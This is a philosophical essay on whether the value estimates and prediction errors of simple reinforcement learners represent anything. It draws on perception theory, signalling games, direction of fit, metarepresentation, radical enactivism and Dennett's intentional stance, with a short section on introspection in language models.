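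Constancy is a reason to think the state is about the distant object rather than the retinal pattern. Many different patterns lead to the same perceptual state, and the friend's height is common to them all. Dretske appealed to many routes with a similar aim, but constancy can be inborn. Many animals can also meet Burge's standard, since it requires neither language nor thought.

The single-cue learner does not meet this requirement. Suppose its juice sensor wears out, so that a full drop now registers as 0.5 instead of 1. The dispenser still releases juice on 80% of trials, but V will drift down to around 0.4. The learner cannot distinguish a weaker sensor from a poorer supply. V averages out chance variation between trials, but it does not correct for conditions that distort the signal.

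Suppose the learner stores a second number for the sensor's sensitivity, and checks it before each trial on a drop of fixed size from its own reserve. If the test drop registers as 0.5, the learner divides each reading by 0.5, so a full drop counts as 1 again and V stays around 0.8. If the dispenser starts to release half-drops instead, the test drop still registers as 1, and V falls as it should. The learner now responds differently to a change in the world and a change in itself, although V is still a single number.

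This is probably not enough for perception in Burge's sense. A kitchen scale that corrects its reading for its own temperature does much the same calculation, and few people would say it perceives flour. Some critics of Burge conclude that his distinction between perception and registration fails. Another possible conclusion is that some forms of constancy are more demanding than others, and that applying a single correction factor is the least demanding. Even then, the best candidate for a perceptual state would be the corrected reading of the present drop, and V would be about juice only because it summarises such readings.

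### This dispenser, or any dispenser

On Burge's account, an animal that perceives attributes properties to particular things. For example, it sees *that* pellet as red. This differs from registering that there is redness around, which picks out no particular thing, just as "it is raining" picks out no particular drop. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, notes that to perceive a particular thing, the animal need not know what makes it the object it is.

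If the learner's light is replaced overnight with an exact duplicate that belongs to another dispenser, the learner will approach the new light the next morning with the old value. If V were about the original light, the learner would have mistaken one light for another. But nothing in its states or behaviour distinguishes that mistake from a correct response to a light of the right kind, so it is simpler to say that V is about lights of that kind. Brown and Young's agents seem similar, since a good part of their preferences depends on shapes and colours, and each episode puts a new object in a new maze. Likewise, if the states of a CoinRun agent that collects coins everywhere are about coins at all, they are about coins in general.

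Suppose a learner faces two identical lamps that move around. It keeps a separate V for each and tracks the lamps continuously, so when they change places, it still goes to the one that has been more rewarding, which now stands where the worse one was. Its values depend on which lamp is which, and it can be wrong about that if it loses track while the lamps cross. This is a better case for reference to a particular object than constancy alone. Tracking is also independent of constancy, since this learner doesn't correct its juice sensor, and the learner with a test drop corrects its readings without tracking any particular object.

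### The algorithm's own environment

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (2021), Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues argue that the frog is a bad guide to systems that learn from reward. A frog's cell fires because of a stimulus, so it makes sense to ask which feature of the stimulus it represents. A value estimate stands for rewards that a system can expect, and the system's task is to gain reward, not to describe the world correctly. Reward also depends on the animal, since sugar rewards a capuchin monkey but not a cat, and rewards the monkey more when the monkey is hungry. They conclude that the question of whether a reward signal is really about glucose, a grapefruit or a fly "simply does not arise".

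Rusanen and colleagues make a related claim about *forward models*, the parts of a planning system that predict what would follow from an action. In reinforcement learning, the "environment" is the set of situations and rewards used to specify the problem. They hold that a forward model represents future states of this formal environment, not real hands grasping real leaves. The formal environment may in turn represent the hand and the leaf, but they deny that the forward model therefore represents them too, because representation is not transitive.

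For the single-cue learner, the formal environment has one situation, in which the light is on, and a reward of 1 or 0. V would be about the expected reward, not about juice. If someone replaced the juice with salt water and the sensor still registered 1, V would be just as accurate. This reading fits what the learner can detect. It also clearly implies that the critic's high estimate at a bare wall in CoinRun is wrong, because no reward follows.

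The argument about chains is weaker. Representation may not *always* pass from one link to the next, but that doesn't mean it never does. A photograph of a map can be a good guide to a city. Moving to a formal environment doesn't remove the indeterminacy either. CoinRun is entirely software and its reward is exactly defined, yet researchers still had to find out whether the agent's states responded to the coin or the wall.

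Animals pose a further problem, because nobody has formally specified their environment. Rusanen and colleagues accept that the content of reward depends on describing a particular organism as a reinforcement learner. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that for living things there is typically no true set of states to discover, because which divisions are useful depends on the animal's goals. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which taxis are free. If several formal descriptions fit the same animal, each supplies its own object for the animal's value estimates, and we again have to choose which object the estimates are about.

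### Reward as evidence of something else

De Font-Reaulx's 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward* offers a different proposal that keeps the comparison with perception. It begins with two requirements for whatever plays the role of reward in people. It has to be simple enough to be an inborn signal that updates value estimates, and it has to be what people are ultimately trying to get. Inborn signals for food, sex and injury meet the first requirement, but if they were also what people are ultimately trying to get, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, seem to fit the second requirement better, but then we need to explain how people learned those goals without already having a goal to learn from.

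De Font-Reaulx's solution is to distinguish what updates an estimate from what the estimate is about. A retinal signal updates our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, a reward signal updates a value estimate, but the estimate is about a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*, and the reward signal is evidence of it. The estimate can also change without a new reward signal, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

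The learner applies the same update as before, but the signal is now noisy evidence. Under standard assumptions, its estimates converge on the right values if the signal is correct on average. Suppose a drop has a basic value of 1, and the sensor registers 1.2 for half of the drops and 0.8 for the other half. Over many trials, V still averages 0.8. If the sensor registers 1.5 for every drop, V averages 1.2, and further training will not correct the error. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a creature whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar.

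Since the rule is the same, the four trials can't show whether V is about the juice signal or about a value behind it. The learner would need some way to treat the signal as misleading. The learner with a test drop does this in a simple way when it discounts a reading because its sensor is at fault. On de Font-Reaulx's view, an agent that knew a button produced its reward signal would discount the signal, as we discount an optical illusion once we know how it works.

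One weakness of the comparison with distance is that distance exists whether or not anyone perceives it, and it helps cause the retinal signal. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes value estimates accurate. In his example, Kurt pursues holiness, and we could fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing were holy. Although a state can be about something that does not exist, as a thought about Santa Claus is, no reward signal can be correct on average about holiness if nothing is holy, and Kurt's estimates then have no true value to approach.

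## Describing, commanding and reporting on the agent's own estimates

Even if V is about the coming juice, it might describe the juice or instruct the learner to get it. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain the same words. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A description should match the world, and a command should get the world to match it.

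Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes descriptive content, which can be true or false, from directive content, which can be satisfied or unsatisfied. If V describes the chance of juice as 0.6875, it is 0.1125 too low, because the true chance is 0.8. If V instead directs the learner to approach with a readiness of 0.6875, the only possible failure is that the learner approaches too eagerly or too slowly, and V itself is not inaccurate.

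Butlin's *Directive Content* (2020) addresses the difference between instructions and descriptions. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, we do not know what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action as having a certain value.

### Two players who learn to signal

In 1969 David Lewis described a game that shows how signals could get content of either kind. In the version given in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith 2012), a sender sees the world but can only make signs, and a receiver who sees only those signs can act. The receiver's acts affect both agents, and they agree about which acts are good in each state of the world. Lewis's players chose their signals and acts rationally, but Brian Skyrms replaced their reasoning with natural selection or trial-and-error learning, so the players no longer need minds.

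Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world, 1 and 2, two signals, A and B, and two acts, 1 and 2. A sender and a receiver both get a reward if the act has the same number as the state. They can learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. In each round, the players draw from the relevant urns, do what the balls indicate, and put them back. After a success, each player adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. After a failure, they change nothing.

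Suppose the players first succeed when the sender uses A in state 1, and next succeed when the sender uses B in state 2.

| | Chance of success in state 1 | Chance of success in state 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After A works in state 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| After B works in state 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The first success makes success in state 2 less likely, because the receiver now tends to respond to A with act 1. But it also makes B the better signal for state 2. If the players succeed in state 2 on the next try, there is a 60% chance they used B. A chance success with one signal in state 1 therefore pushes the players towards using the other signal in state 2. If they had first succeeded with B in state 1, the signals would probably have ended up the other way round.

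Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that players who learn in this way will, with probability 1, come to succeed almost all the time. The proof covers two equally likely states. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, the receiver can succeed in 90% of rounds by always choosing act 1, so there is much less to gain from signals. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, explain that evolving populations often stop there, in a *pooling equilibrium*, where senders use the same signal in both states and receivers ignore it. An individual who starts attending to signals does worse among such partners, because their signals carry no information.

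When there are more states, learning can also stop before the signals distinguish all of them. Suppose there are three equally likely states, with three signals and three acts. The sender might use A in both state 1 and state 2, and use B or C in state 3. The receiver responds to A sometimes with act 1 and sometimes with act 2, and to B or C with act 3. The players always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in the other two, which is two thirds of the time overall. Neither can do better by changing alone. If the sender tried B in state 1, for example, the receiver would choose act 3 and both would lose. Some simulated populations end up in this position, so success-driven learning can produce signals that carry information but miss distinctions useful to both players.

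### How a signal shifts the probabilities

Skyrms measures a signal's content by how much it changes the probability of each state of the world. For each state, we divide the probability given the signal by the probability without it, and take the base-2 logarithm. The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if it makes the state less likely.

Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the sender uses A 90% of the time in state 1 and 10% of the time in state 2. When A appears, the probability of state 1 is 0.9 and the probability of state 2 is 0.1. The content of A is a list of two numbers:

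log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 for state 1

log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 for state 2

To get the average shift, we weight these numbers by the new probabilities: 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits. Unlike this average and mutual information, the list also shows which state the signal favours.

Skyrms treats ordinary statements as a special case. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and a signal raises the probability of the first to 0.6 and the second to 0.4, leaving the other two at zero. The signal's content is then ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩. Because the signal rules out the last two states, we can express its content as "state 1 or state 2".

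We can treat V as a signal inside the single-cue learner. The update rule is the sender, since it responds to the juice and sets V, and the approach mechanism is the receiver, since it uses V and has no other access to the juice. Suppose the dispenser is equally likely to be rich, with a 0.8 chance of juice, or poor, with a 0.2 chance. A V of at least 0.5 then has the content ⟨0.68, −1.32⟩ for the rich and poor settings. It favours the rich setting but doesn't rule out the poor one, so on Skyrms's view we cannot express its content as "the dispenser is rich".

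### Making room for a false signal

Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards, and they sometimes give it when they see a cheetah. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* shows that Skyrms's account of content cannot treat this as a false alarm, though that is the natural description. On Skyrms's account, a signal has the content "not state 2" only if nobody ever sends it in state 2. Sending it in state 2 is the only way it could be false, so no signal is ever false. If monkeys also give the leopard call for cheetahs, its content is at most "a leopard or a cheetah is near", which is true whichever animal they see.

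Fred Dretske had already given reasons not to relax the rule by letting a signal exclude any state whose probability it reduces to, say, 0.01. Under the relaxed rule, a signal could carry the information that there is a leopard and the information that it is hungry, but not the information that there is a hungry leopard, because two claims that are each 99% likely may be only 98% likely together. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals, because each step would add a little doubt.

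Birch keeps Skyrms's strict rule but applies it to a *separating equilibrium*, a stable arrangement in which the sender always uses a different signal for each state. Birch proposes that a signal now means what it would mean at the separating equilibrium nearest to the present arrangement. If the sender uses A 90% of the time in state 1 and 10% of the time in state 2, the nearest separating equilibrium is presumably one in which the sender uses A only in state 1. The content of A is then "state 1", and the signal is false whenever the sender uses it in state 2.

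The word "nearest" is a difficulty because, as Birch admits, it could mean the arrangement that takes the least change to reach, the one that takes the least time, or something else. These will often be the same arrangement, but when they differ, there may be no fact about which is nearest. Some games also have no separating equilibrium. For these, Birch looks for the smallest change to the game that would create one, which makes a signal's present meaning depend on a different game from the one being played.

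Shea and colleagues instead ask why the players keep using the signal. They define *functional content* only for signals in a system that some selection process keeps at equilibrium. A signal's functional content consists of the states of the world in which both players do better than they would without signals. If there are several, they give more weight to states that are more likely given the signal and to states in which the players gain more.

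They apply this to a mating display that only high-quality males can give easily. A male gets a payoff of 2 for mating and 1 for not mating. Displaying lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 0.25 and a low-quality male's by 0.5. A female gets 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one and 1 for refusing. In one stable arrangement, all high-quality males and some low-quality males display, and females accept half of the males that display. A low-quality male has the same expected payoff whether or not he displays, since displaying gives him a 50% chance of gaining 1 but lowers his payoff by 0.5. A displaying male is equally likely to be high or low quality, so a female's expected payoff is 1 whether she accepts or refuses.

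The display rules out neither kind of male, so on Skyrms's account we cannot put its content into words. But the display benefits both the male and the female only when he is of high quality, so its functional content is "high quality". Shea and colleagues can therefore say that a low-quality male who displays sends a false signal, and that he deceives the female if she accepts him. Nothing is wrong with the low-quality male, who is pursuing his own interests, so the example also illustrates Birch's objection to treating all false signals as malfunctions.

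Functional content gives an odd result when there are too few signals. Another of Shea and colleagues' cases has three states but only two signals. The sender uses A in both state 1 and state 2, and the receiver always responds with the act that is best for state 1. In state 2 this act gives the players no more than they would get on average without signals, so the functional content of A is just "state 1". A is therefore false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, although both players are doing as well as they can with two signals. It would be more natural to call A vague than false.

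Functional content still has an advantage over Dretske's early account, which had trouble with a learner that never stops learning, because the rules that set and use V can be stable even though V keeps changing. Suppose selection has given an animal such rules. The animal approaches the light only when V is at least 0.5, and approaching benefits it at the rich setting but not at the poor one. The functional content of a V of 0.5 or more is then "the dispenser is rich". This content is false whenever the dispenser is at the poor setting but happened to release a drop on the latest trial. An engineer's learner with the same rules would have no functional content unless some selection process kept those rules in place.

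### Deciding between a description and a command

When signalling works perfectly, the sender sends A only in state 1, and the receiver responds with act 1. We could translate A as "state 1 obtains" or as "do act 1". Skyrms's measure doesn't favour either translation, since it applies equally to states and acts. In the two-state game, A carries one bit of information about the state and one about the act.

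Lewis suggested distinguishing descriptions from commands by which player has discretion, and in 2007 Simon Huttegger developed this idea for signals that evolve. For example, a lookout on a cliff might raise a flag when there are fish in the north bay. The flag is a description if the crew considers it along with the state of its nets and the fuel in the tank before deciding whether to sail. It is a command if the lookout considers all of this and the crew sails whenever the flag goes up. The flag might go up on the same days in both cases.

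In the single-cue learner, formulas fix both the update and the approach, so nothing has discretion and the test gives no result. A small change to the learner would produce one. Suppose its readiness to approach is h times V, where h is a number between 0 and 1 that represents its thirst. A V of 0.6875 then produces a readiness of 0.6875 when h is 1, but only about 0.07 when h is 0.1. V can no longer be an instruction to approach with a fixed readiness, because the readiness also depends on thirst. It now works more like the flag that the crew considers alongside its fuel. Similarly, the critic in the CoinRun agents estimates value while the actor chooses the moves, so the critic's number is a better candidate for a description than V is in the simplest learner.

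Ruth Millikan argued in 1995 that the simplest signals are descriptions and commands at once. She called them *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. The chicks can act on the call without combining it with a separate desire for food. Millikan thought that pure descriptions and pure commands require more complex minds, which can combine a fact with a goal.

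If V has content at all in the single-cue learner, the best reading seems to be that it means both that juice is this likely and that the learner should approach this readily. The two halves can succeed or fail separately. If someone turns the dispenser down and the learner approaches as readily as V requires, the learner has obeyed the command, but the description now overstates how likely juice is. Giving the learner a thirst number, h, separates the two roles, so that V describes how likely juice is and the product hV pushes the learner to act.

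A critic could object that we have called V a command only because it causes something. Our hearts cause oxygen to reach our tissues, but they do not command the blood to carry it. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract does not command the muscle either. Ward calls such states *triggers*, the counterpart of the detectors that Ramsey compared to firing pins. Ward counts a state as a directive representation only if it helps bring about an outcome in a way not tied to any particular behaviour. Such a state helps explain how a system achieves the same result when conditions change.

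On Ward's test, whether V has directive content depends on how the learner gets to the light. If V only speeds up one fixed movement, it is a trigger. If the learner walks round a barrier or takes another path when the floor is wet, and V helps it reach the light in each case, then V could direct it to be near the light. We can't tell from the description of the single-cue learner which of these V does. Ward concludes that we should attribute directive content more sparingly. This is a useful check on Millikan's view, because otherwise almost any link in a chain of causes could count as partly a command.

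### Does an error signal represent an estimate?

The prediction error may be about something closer to home than juice. Nicholas Shea, in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), argues that it is about another of the learner's representations. The argument has three premises:

1. A state is a *metarepresentation* if the conditions under which it is correct or satisfied concern the content of another representation.
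2. A value estimate is a representation. Its content is the average reward that a given action will bring.
3. The error is correct if the represented reward differs from the reward that has just arrived by the amount the error indicates. It is satisfied if the learner then revises the estimate up or down in proportion.

The error is therefore a metarepresentation. It is also what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu, because it both describes an estimate and commands a change to it.

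The first premise excludes many states that concern a representation but not its content. If I point at a price tag and say that it came from a dot-matrix printer, I am talking about the tag itself, whereas if I say that the price is lower than last week, I am talking about what the tag represents. Shea's condition does not require the learner to have a *concept* of representation or to know that it has a mind. Researchers have found such error signals in humans, other primates and rodents, and perhaps in insects, so on this view metarepresentation may be very widespread.

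The third premise can be put too strongly. On the fourth trial, V was 0.375 and a drop arrived, so the error was 0.625. On Shea's account, the error then represents the estimate as 0.625 below the reward that has just come, and it calls for an increase. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* makes the stronger claim that the error represents the estimate as *inaccurate*. But suppose V is exactly 0.8, the true chance of juice. A drop still produces an error of 0.2, and an omission produces an error of −0.8. If each error represented the estimate as inaccurate, its content would be false on every trial. The weaker content, that the estimate differs from the latest reward, avoids this result.

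On a more deflationary reading, the error only compares rewards. A weather presenter who announces that today is three degrees warmer than usual is talking about temperatures, not about anyone's estimate of them. Similarly, an error of 0.625 might mean only that this reward was 0.625 greater than usual, without referring to any representation of reward.

These readings give different results if the stored estimate goes wrong. Suppose a memory fault changes V from 0.375 to 0.1 just before the fourth trial. The next drop then produces an error of 0.9 instead of 0.625. If the error compares the drop with the usual reward, it is now misleading, because the usual reward has not changed. The case favours Shea's reading, on which the error compares the drop with the learner's estimate, because the error is then exactly right and leads to the larger correction that the faulty estimate needs.

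The way the learner uses the error also favours this reading. The learner changes its estimate, V, in response to the error, and V has to change for the error to have done its job. A thermostat also compares the room's temperature with a setting, but it uses the difference to change the room.

A critic can accept all this and still say that the error concerns only the number in memory, as the remark about the printer concerns only the tag. In this learner, the stored number and the reward it supposedly represents never vary independently, so it is hard to show that the error is about one and not the other. The subtraction does depend on V being on the same scale as reward, which suggests that what V stands for matters, but this reply assumes the second premise. If V represents nothing, the error has no content to be about and is just one number that adjusts another. Shea's argument shows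 how to get from representation to metarepresentation, but it must assume that V represents something.

### Higher-order representation in language models

Philosophers also call metarepresentations *higher-order representations*. People form them when they reflect on their own thoughts or judge how sure they are of a memory. Some researchers have suggested that such representations could also explain why language models seem able to describe and predict their own behaviour. Butlin's *Higher-order representation in AI* (2026) examines whether large language models have them. According to Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, Butlin concludes that there is prima facie but not conclusive evidence that they do.

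Shea's argument does not settle the matter for language models, even those trained with reinforcement learning. The training software typically computes the errors and uses them to adjust the model's weights, and the finished model runs without computing these errors. Any higher-order representation in the finished model would have to be among its activations, and researchers would have to find it there.

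Behaviour alone is weak evidence that a model represents its own states. Suppose a model answers "I'm not sure" when someone asks about the length of an obscure river. It may have represented its own lack of knowledge, or it may have learned that people are usually unsure about obscure rivers. In the second case, its answer depends on a first-order state, which represents the river and not the model's own state. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that it is hard to find behaviour that a model could produce only by representing its own states, because first-order states can often produce the same behaviour.

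If researchers weakened the model's information about the river without changing the question, and the model gave a less confident answer, that would show that its answer depends on its internal state and not just on the wording. It still would not show that the answer *represents* that state. The single-cue learner's approach also depends on V, but nobody would conclude that moving towards a light is a report about V.

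Judgements of confidence are harder to classify. Sprevak and Fallon report that Megan Peters and Hojjat Azimi Asrari regard the brain's measures of its perceptual uncertainty as higher-order representations. Suppose the learner that counts its drops also stores a margin of error. If juice has come on three quarters of trials, the margin is about 0.22 after 4 trials and about 0.007 after 4,000. The margin could be about how reliable the estimate is, or about how much juice the learner has sampled. If the learner uses the margin to decide how far to revise the estimate, the margin works like the prediction error, and Shea's argument gives some reason to call it higher-order. If the learner uses it only to choose between lights, the second, simpler reading is enough. The same margin can have both uses, so there may be no sharp line between a model that represents the world as uncertain and one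 that represents its own estimate as unreliable.

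## Arguments that such states have no content

Shea's argument about the prediction error assumes that V represents something, and the main reason to think so is that learning or selection gave V a function. Radical enactivists accept that V has this function but deny that it represents anything. Enactivism is the view that a mind consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, and the radical version holds that the most basic of these dealings have no content. Unlike Searle's argument, theirs does not depend on consciousness.

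### A target without a description

Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, hold that a state has content only if it represents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or accurate. They argue that the natural sciences' usual materials cannot explain such states:

1. Reliable covariation and matching structures are common in nature, and neither sets a standard that a state could fail to meet.
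2. Natural selection does set a standard. A frog that snaps and catches nothing has failed at what snapping is for. But this is a standard for the frog's activity, not a standard of truth or accuracy.
3. The frog's history, and the correspondences between its states and its surroundings, fully explain the activity. Content would add nothing.

Hutto and Myin call this the Hard Problem of Content. A hummingbird's beak illustrates the second step. The beak can be too short for a flower, and the bird may go hungry, but the beak does not describe the flower inaccurately. On their view, a V of 0.6875 could likewise be too low for an animal's good without being inaccurate about the juice.

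On their view, the frog's snapping still has a target, but nothing in the frog specifies that target in a way that could be true or false. They call this kind of directedness *Ur-intentionality*, from the German prefix for something original. The frog's activity has an intentional object but no intentional content, much as an arrow can miss its target without being false. Suppose an animal uses the single-cue learner's rule because its ancestors got juice by approaching lights. Its approach is directed at juice even when the dispenser is empty, in which case it misses.

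Hutto and Myin think this removes the indeterminacy problem. "Fly", "food" and "speck" can all describe the same thing, and if a state describes nothing, we don't have to decide which of them is its content. The proposal works less well when the candidates are different things. When the imaginary kimu climb each morning, they get both a red sunrise and safety from the snorf, and we still have to decide which of these the climb is directed at.

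Another worry is that directedness without content is only stimulus and response. Hutto and Myin reply that living agents can adapt, and so do more than react to stimuli, without representing anything. It is doubtful that the single-cue learner is such an agent, since a formula fixes each of its responses. An engineered learner also has no history of natural selection, so it would be directed at something only if training or design could play the same role.

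The disagreement with teleosemantics is about what accuracy requires. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain find two criteria in the argument. A contentful state must be capable of truth, and it must be *intensional*, as Ava's belief is when it concerns Hesperus but not Phosphorus. The argument succeeds only if teleosemantics must meet both criteria and fails to do so. V almost certainly isn't intensional, because 0.6875 does not present the juice as sweet rather than wet. But a thermometer reading can be inaccurate without presenting the temperature in one way rather than another, so accuracy does not seem to require intensionality.

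A defender of teleosemantics can say that each value of V corresponds to a particular chance of juice, and that this pairing, together with V's function, gives V an accuracy condition. Hutto and Myin could answer that each length of beak also corresponds to a particular depth of flower. The cases differ in a relevant way, since drops of juice keep resetting V and another mechanism reads it, whereas flowers do not reset a bird's beak. The central question is whether this difference is enough for accuracy or is just one more causal fact.

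Hutto and Myin have to explain where content does come from. They hold that it began with social practices, especially language, in which people hold themselves to standards. Taking part in a practice requires cognition, and cognition requires intentionality, so this account would be circular if all intentionality required content. Hutto and Myin avoid the circle by holding that ur-intentionality has no content. Other critics argue that if selection cannot produce standards of truth, social practices cannot either. Hutto and Myin answer that they can draw on a wider range of sciences, such as anthropology and developmental psychology, which suggests where to look for an explanation but does not yet provide one.

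### Standing in for what has not happened

Hutto and Myin argue that a person can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. Rusanen and colleagues reply that this kind of account may be enough for a fly, which has little inertia and few choices, but a person must coordinate eyes, limbs and posture, and may need to judge movements they have never tried. A reinforcement learner that plans can judge such movements using value estimates and a forward model, which stand in for outcomes that have not happened yet. Rusanen and colleagues argue that enactivists have attacked only representations that describe how things are, as percepts do.

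Planning is hard to explain by appealing only to what has worked before. Suppose a learner knows that the left-hand door leads to a hall, and someone then carries the learner into the hall, where it finds juice for the first time. If it can plan, it will take the left-hand door next time, even though going through that door has never brought it juice.

The single-cue learner does nothing like this. Its V is high because of earlier drops, much as a footpath is worn because of earlier walkers. The path is a good guide to where people will walk tomorrow, but it does not stand in for those people. So the fact that an outcome lies in the future is not enough to make V a representation of it.

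Even in the planner's case, the reply does not address Hutto and Myin's central premise that content requires a standard of truth or accuracy. Rusanen and colleagues say that these states succeed by maximising reward, not by being true or accurate, and they deny that a reward signal has satisfaction conditions. If value estimates have none either, Hutto and Myin can accept them as useful internal states without content. Rusanen and colleagues could say instead that an estimate is accurate when it matches the average reward that follows. They would then have to show that this match amounts to accuracy and not just a useful correspondence. Without that step, they assume content when they say that the estimates represent outcomes.

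### Mistakes and misrepresentation

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski accept Hutto and Myin's definition of content and argue that some learners must have content in that sense. In their main example, Alice is waiting for the 9:05 bus to her university, but the company cancelled the service the day before. Her action will fail, although she is not irrational. A rational person who represented the situation adequately would choose a means likely to work, so Bielecka and Miłkowski conclude that Alice does not represent it adequately.

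This conclusion is weaker than it looks because it assumes that Alice represents the bus service somehow. A stone doesn't represent its situation adequately either, but it doesn't misrepresent it, because it doesn't represent it at all. The assumption is easy to grant for Alice, who remembers the timetable. But Bielecka and Miłkowski also discuss a dog that looks for a bone its owner has already taken away, and Hutto and Myin could say that the dog's search is directed at the bone and fails to reach it.

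Bielecka and Miłkowski's second argument is that learning from mistakes makes actions more successful by making a representation more accurate. People can adjust their actions in response to masked signals, which they never consciously notice. Social practices are unlikely to guide adjustments that people are unaware of, and solitary animals also learn from their mistakes. If the argument is right, content did not begin with social practices.

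Bielecka and Miłkowski deny that every prediction error is a sign of content. A Watt governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady by closing a valve when the engine runs too fast. It responds to a discrepancy, but they call it merely functional because nothing in it is sensitive to whether its measurement is accurate. A controller with two independent speed gauges could track their accuracy by comparing them. For the same reason, they deny that machine learning produces representations just by computing the difference between expected and actual values. Many networks do not change after training and so detect no discrepancies, though one that kept updating might track accuracy.

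By this standard, the single-cue learner's error does not show that V has content, because the learner has no second source to check its readings against. The learner that tests its sensor on a drop of known size comes closer to meeting the standard.

Bielecka and Miłkowski address the argument more directly than Rusanen and colleagues do, because they accept that content requires conditions of satisfaction. But if one gauge's departure from a set speed is only a physical difference, Hutto and Myin can say the same about a difference between two gauges. They can agree that two gauges control an engine better than one but deny that this involves accuracy. Bielecka and Miłkowski identify a more demanding kind of learning, but they assume content when they describe it as sensitivity to accuracy.

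Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist, raised a similar case in an exchange with Hutto and Myin. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. It sings badly at first and gradually matches the adult's song by listening to itself. A bird that has gone deaf never learns the song correctly. Thomson argued that the bird must store a representation of the song and compute how far its own singing departs from it. Myin replied that listening changes the bird's brain in ways that correspond to the song, and that this is "specificity without specification". For Thomson, this systematic correspondence is already information, and it counts as representation once the bird has the function of using it to guide its singing. They agree that the deaf bird will fail but disagree about how to describe the change in the brain.

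### Real computation with content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan takes a position between these two. A theory in cognitive science identifies a mathematical function that a system computes and the internal states and steps it uses to compute it. Egan holds that these are real features of the system, and so is the states' "mathematical content", the numbers or other mathematical objects they stand for. She calls the everyday content, such as "there is an edge here" or "juice is likely", a *gloss*. Theorists add it to connect the computation with the ability they want to explain, and they choose it partly to suit that purpose.

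On this view, the single-cue learner really computes V + α(r − V), and after four trials one of its states really stands for 0.6875. If a fault made it add V to r instead of subtracting it, it would be computing the wrong function. Replacing the juice with puffs of air would not change the function it computes.

But whether V represents the chance of juice then depends on our purposes. Someone who studies how animals find food can describe V as an estimate of that chance, while someone who studies memory can describe it as a record of past drops. These descriptions do not conflict, because they serve different explanations. This removes the problem of finding the one thing V really represents, but it also makes V's error depend on a description that somebody finds useful.

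A critic can ask why only the everyday content should be a gloss. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if a high voltage means "true", but "or" if it means "false". A memory that holds the binary digits 1011 could stand for 0.6875 or for 11, depending on where we put the binary point. If our purposes also settle which of these interpretations applies, less of the computation is independent of us than Egan's view requires. A critic can also object that if the content of theorists' own thoughts is a gloss, somebody has to provide that gloss.

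Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, gives a related account of why representational talk is useful in science. Someone who finds a computer on a beach will probably describe its electrical impulses as 1s and 0s, and use logic to model how its parts affect one another. Researchers also describe a pin and slot in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This helps them work out how the device functions, whether or not it really represents the moon. In the same way, calling V an "estimate" leads us to expect it to move towards the rewards, so the name can be useful even if V has no content.

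### Content as a pattern that makes behaviour predictable

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in great detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs. Having a particular belief is simply a matter of the most predictive interpretation including that belief.

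If correct predictions were enough to show that something has beliefs, everything might seem to qualify. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit.

Content does not disappear just because a cleverer observer can make predictions without it. Dennett imagines Martians who use physics alone to predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. They would still miss the objective fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had almost the same effect on the market.

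If we treat the single-cue learner as an agent that wants juice and thinks it fairly likely, we correctly predict that it will approach the light. But we can predict this more precisely from its update rule. Suppose that juice comes 100 times in a row and then fails to come once. A rational agent would normally still think juice very likely, but the learner's V falls from almost 1 to about 0.5. We could correct the prediction by adding a belief that dispensers change suddenly, but we would be deriving that belief from the rule, much as we derived the lectern's beliefs from its stillness.

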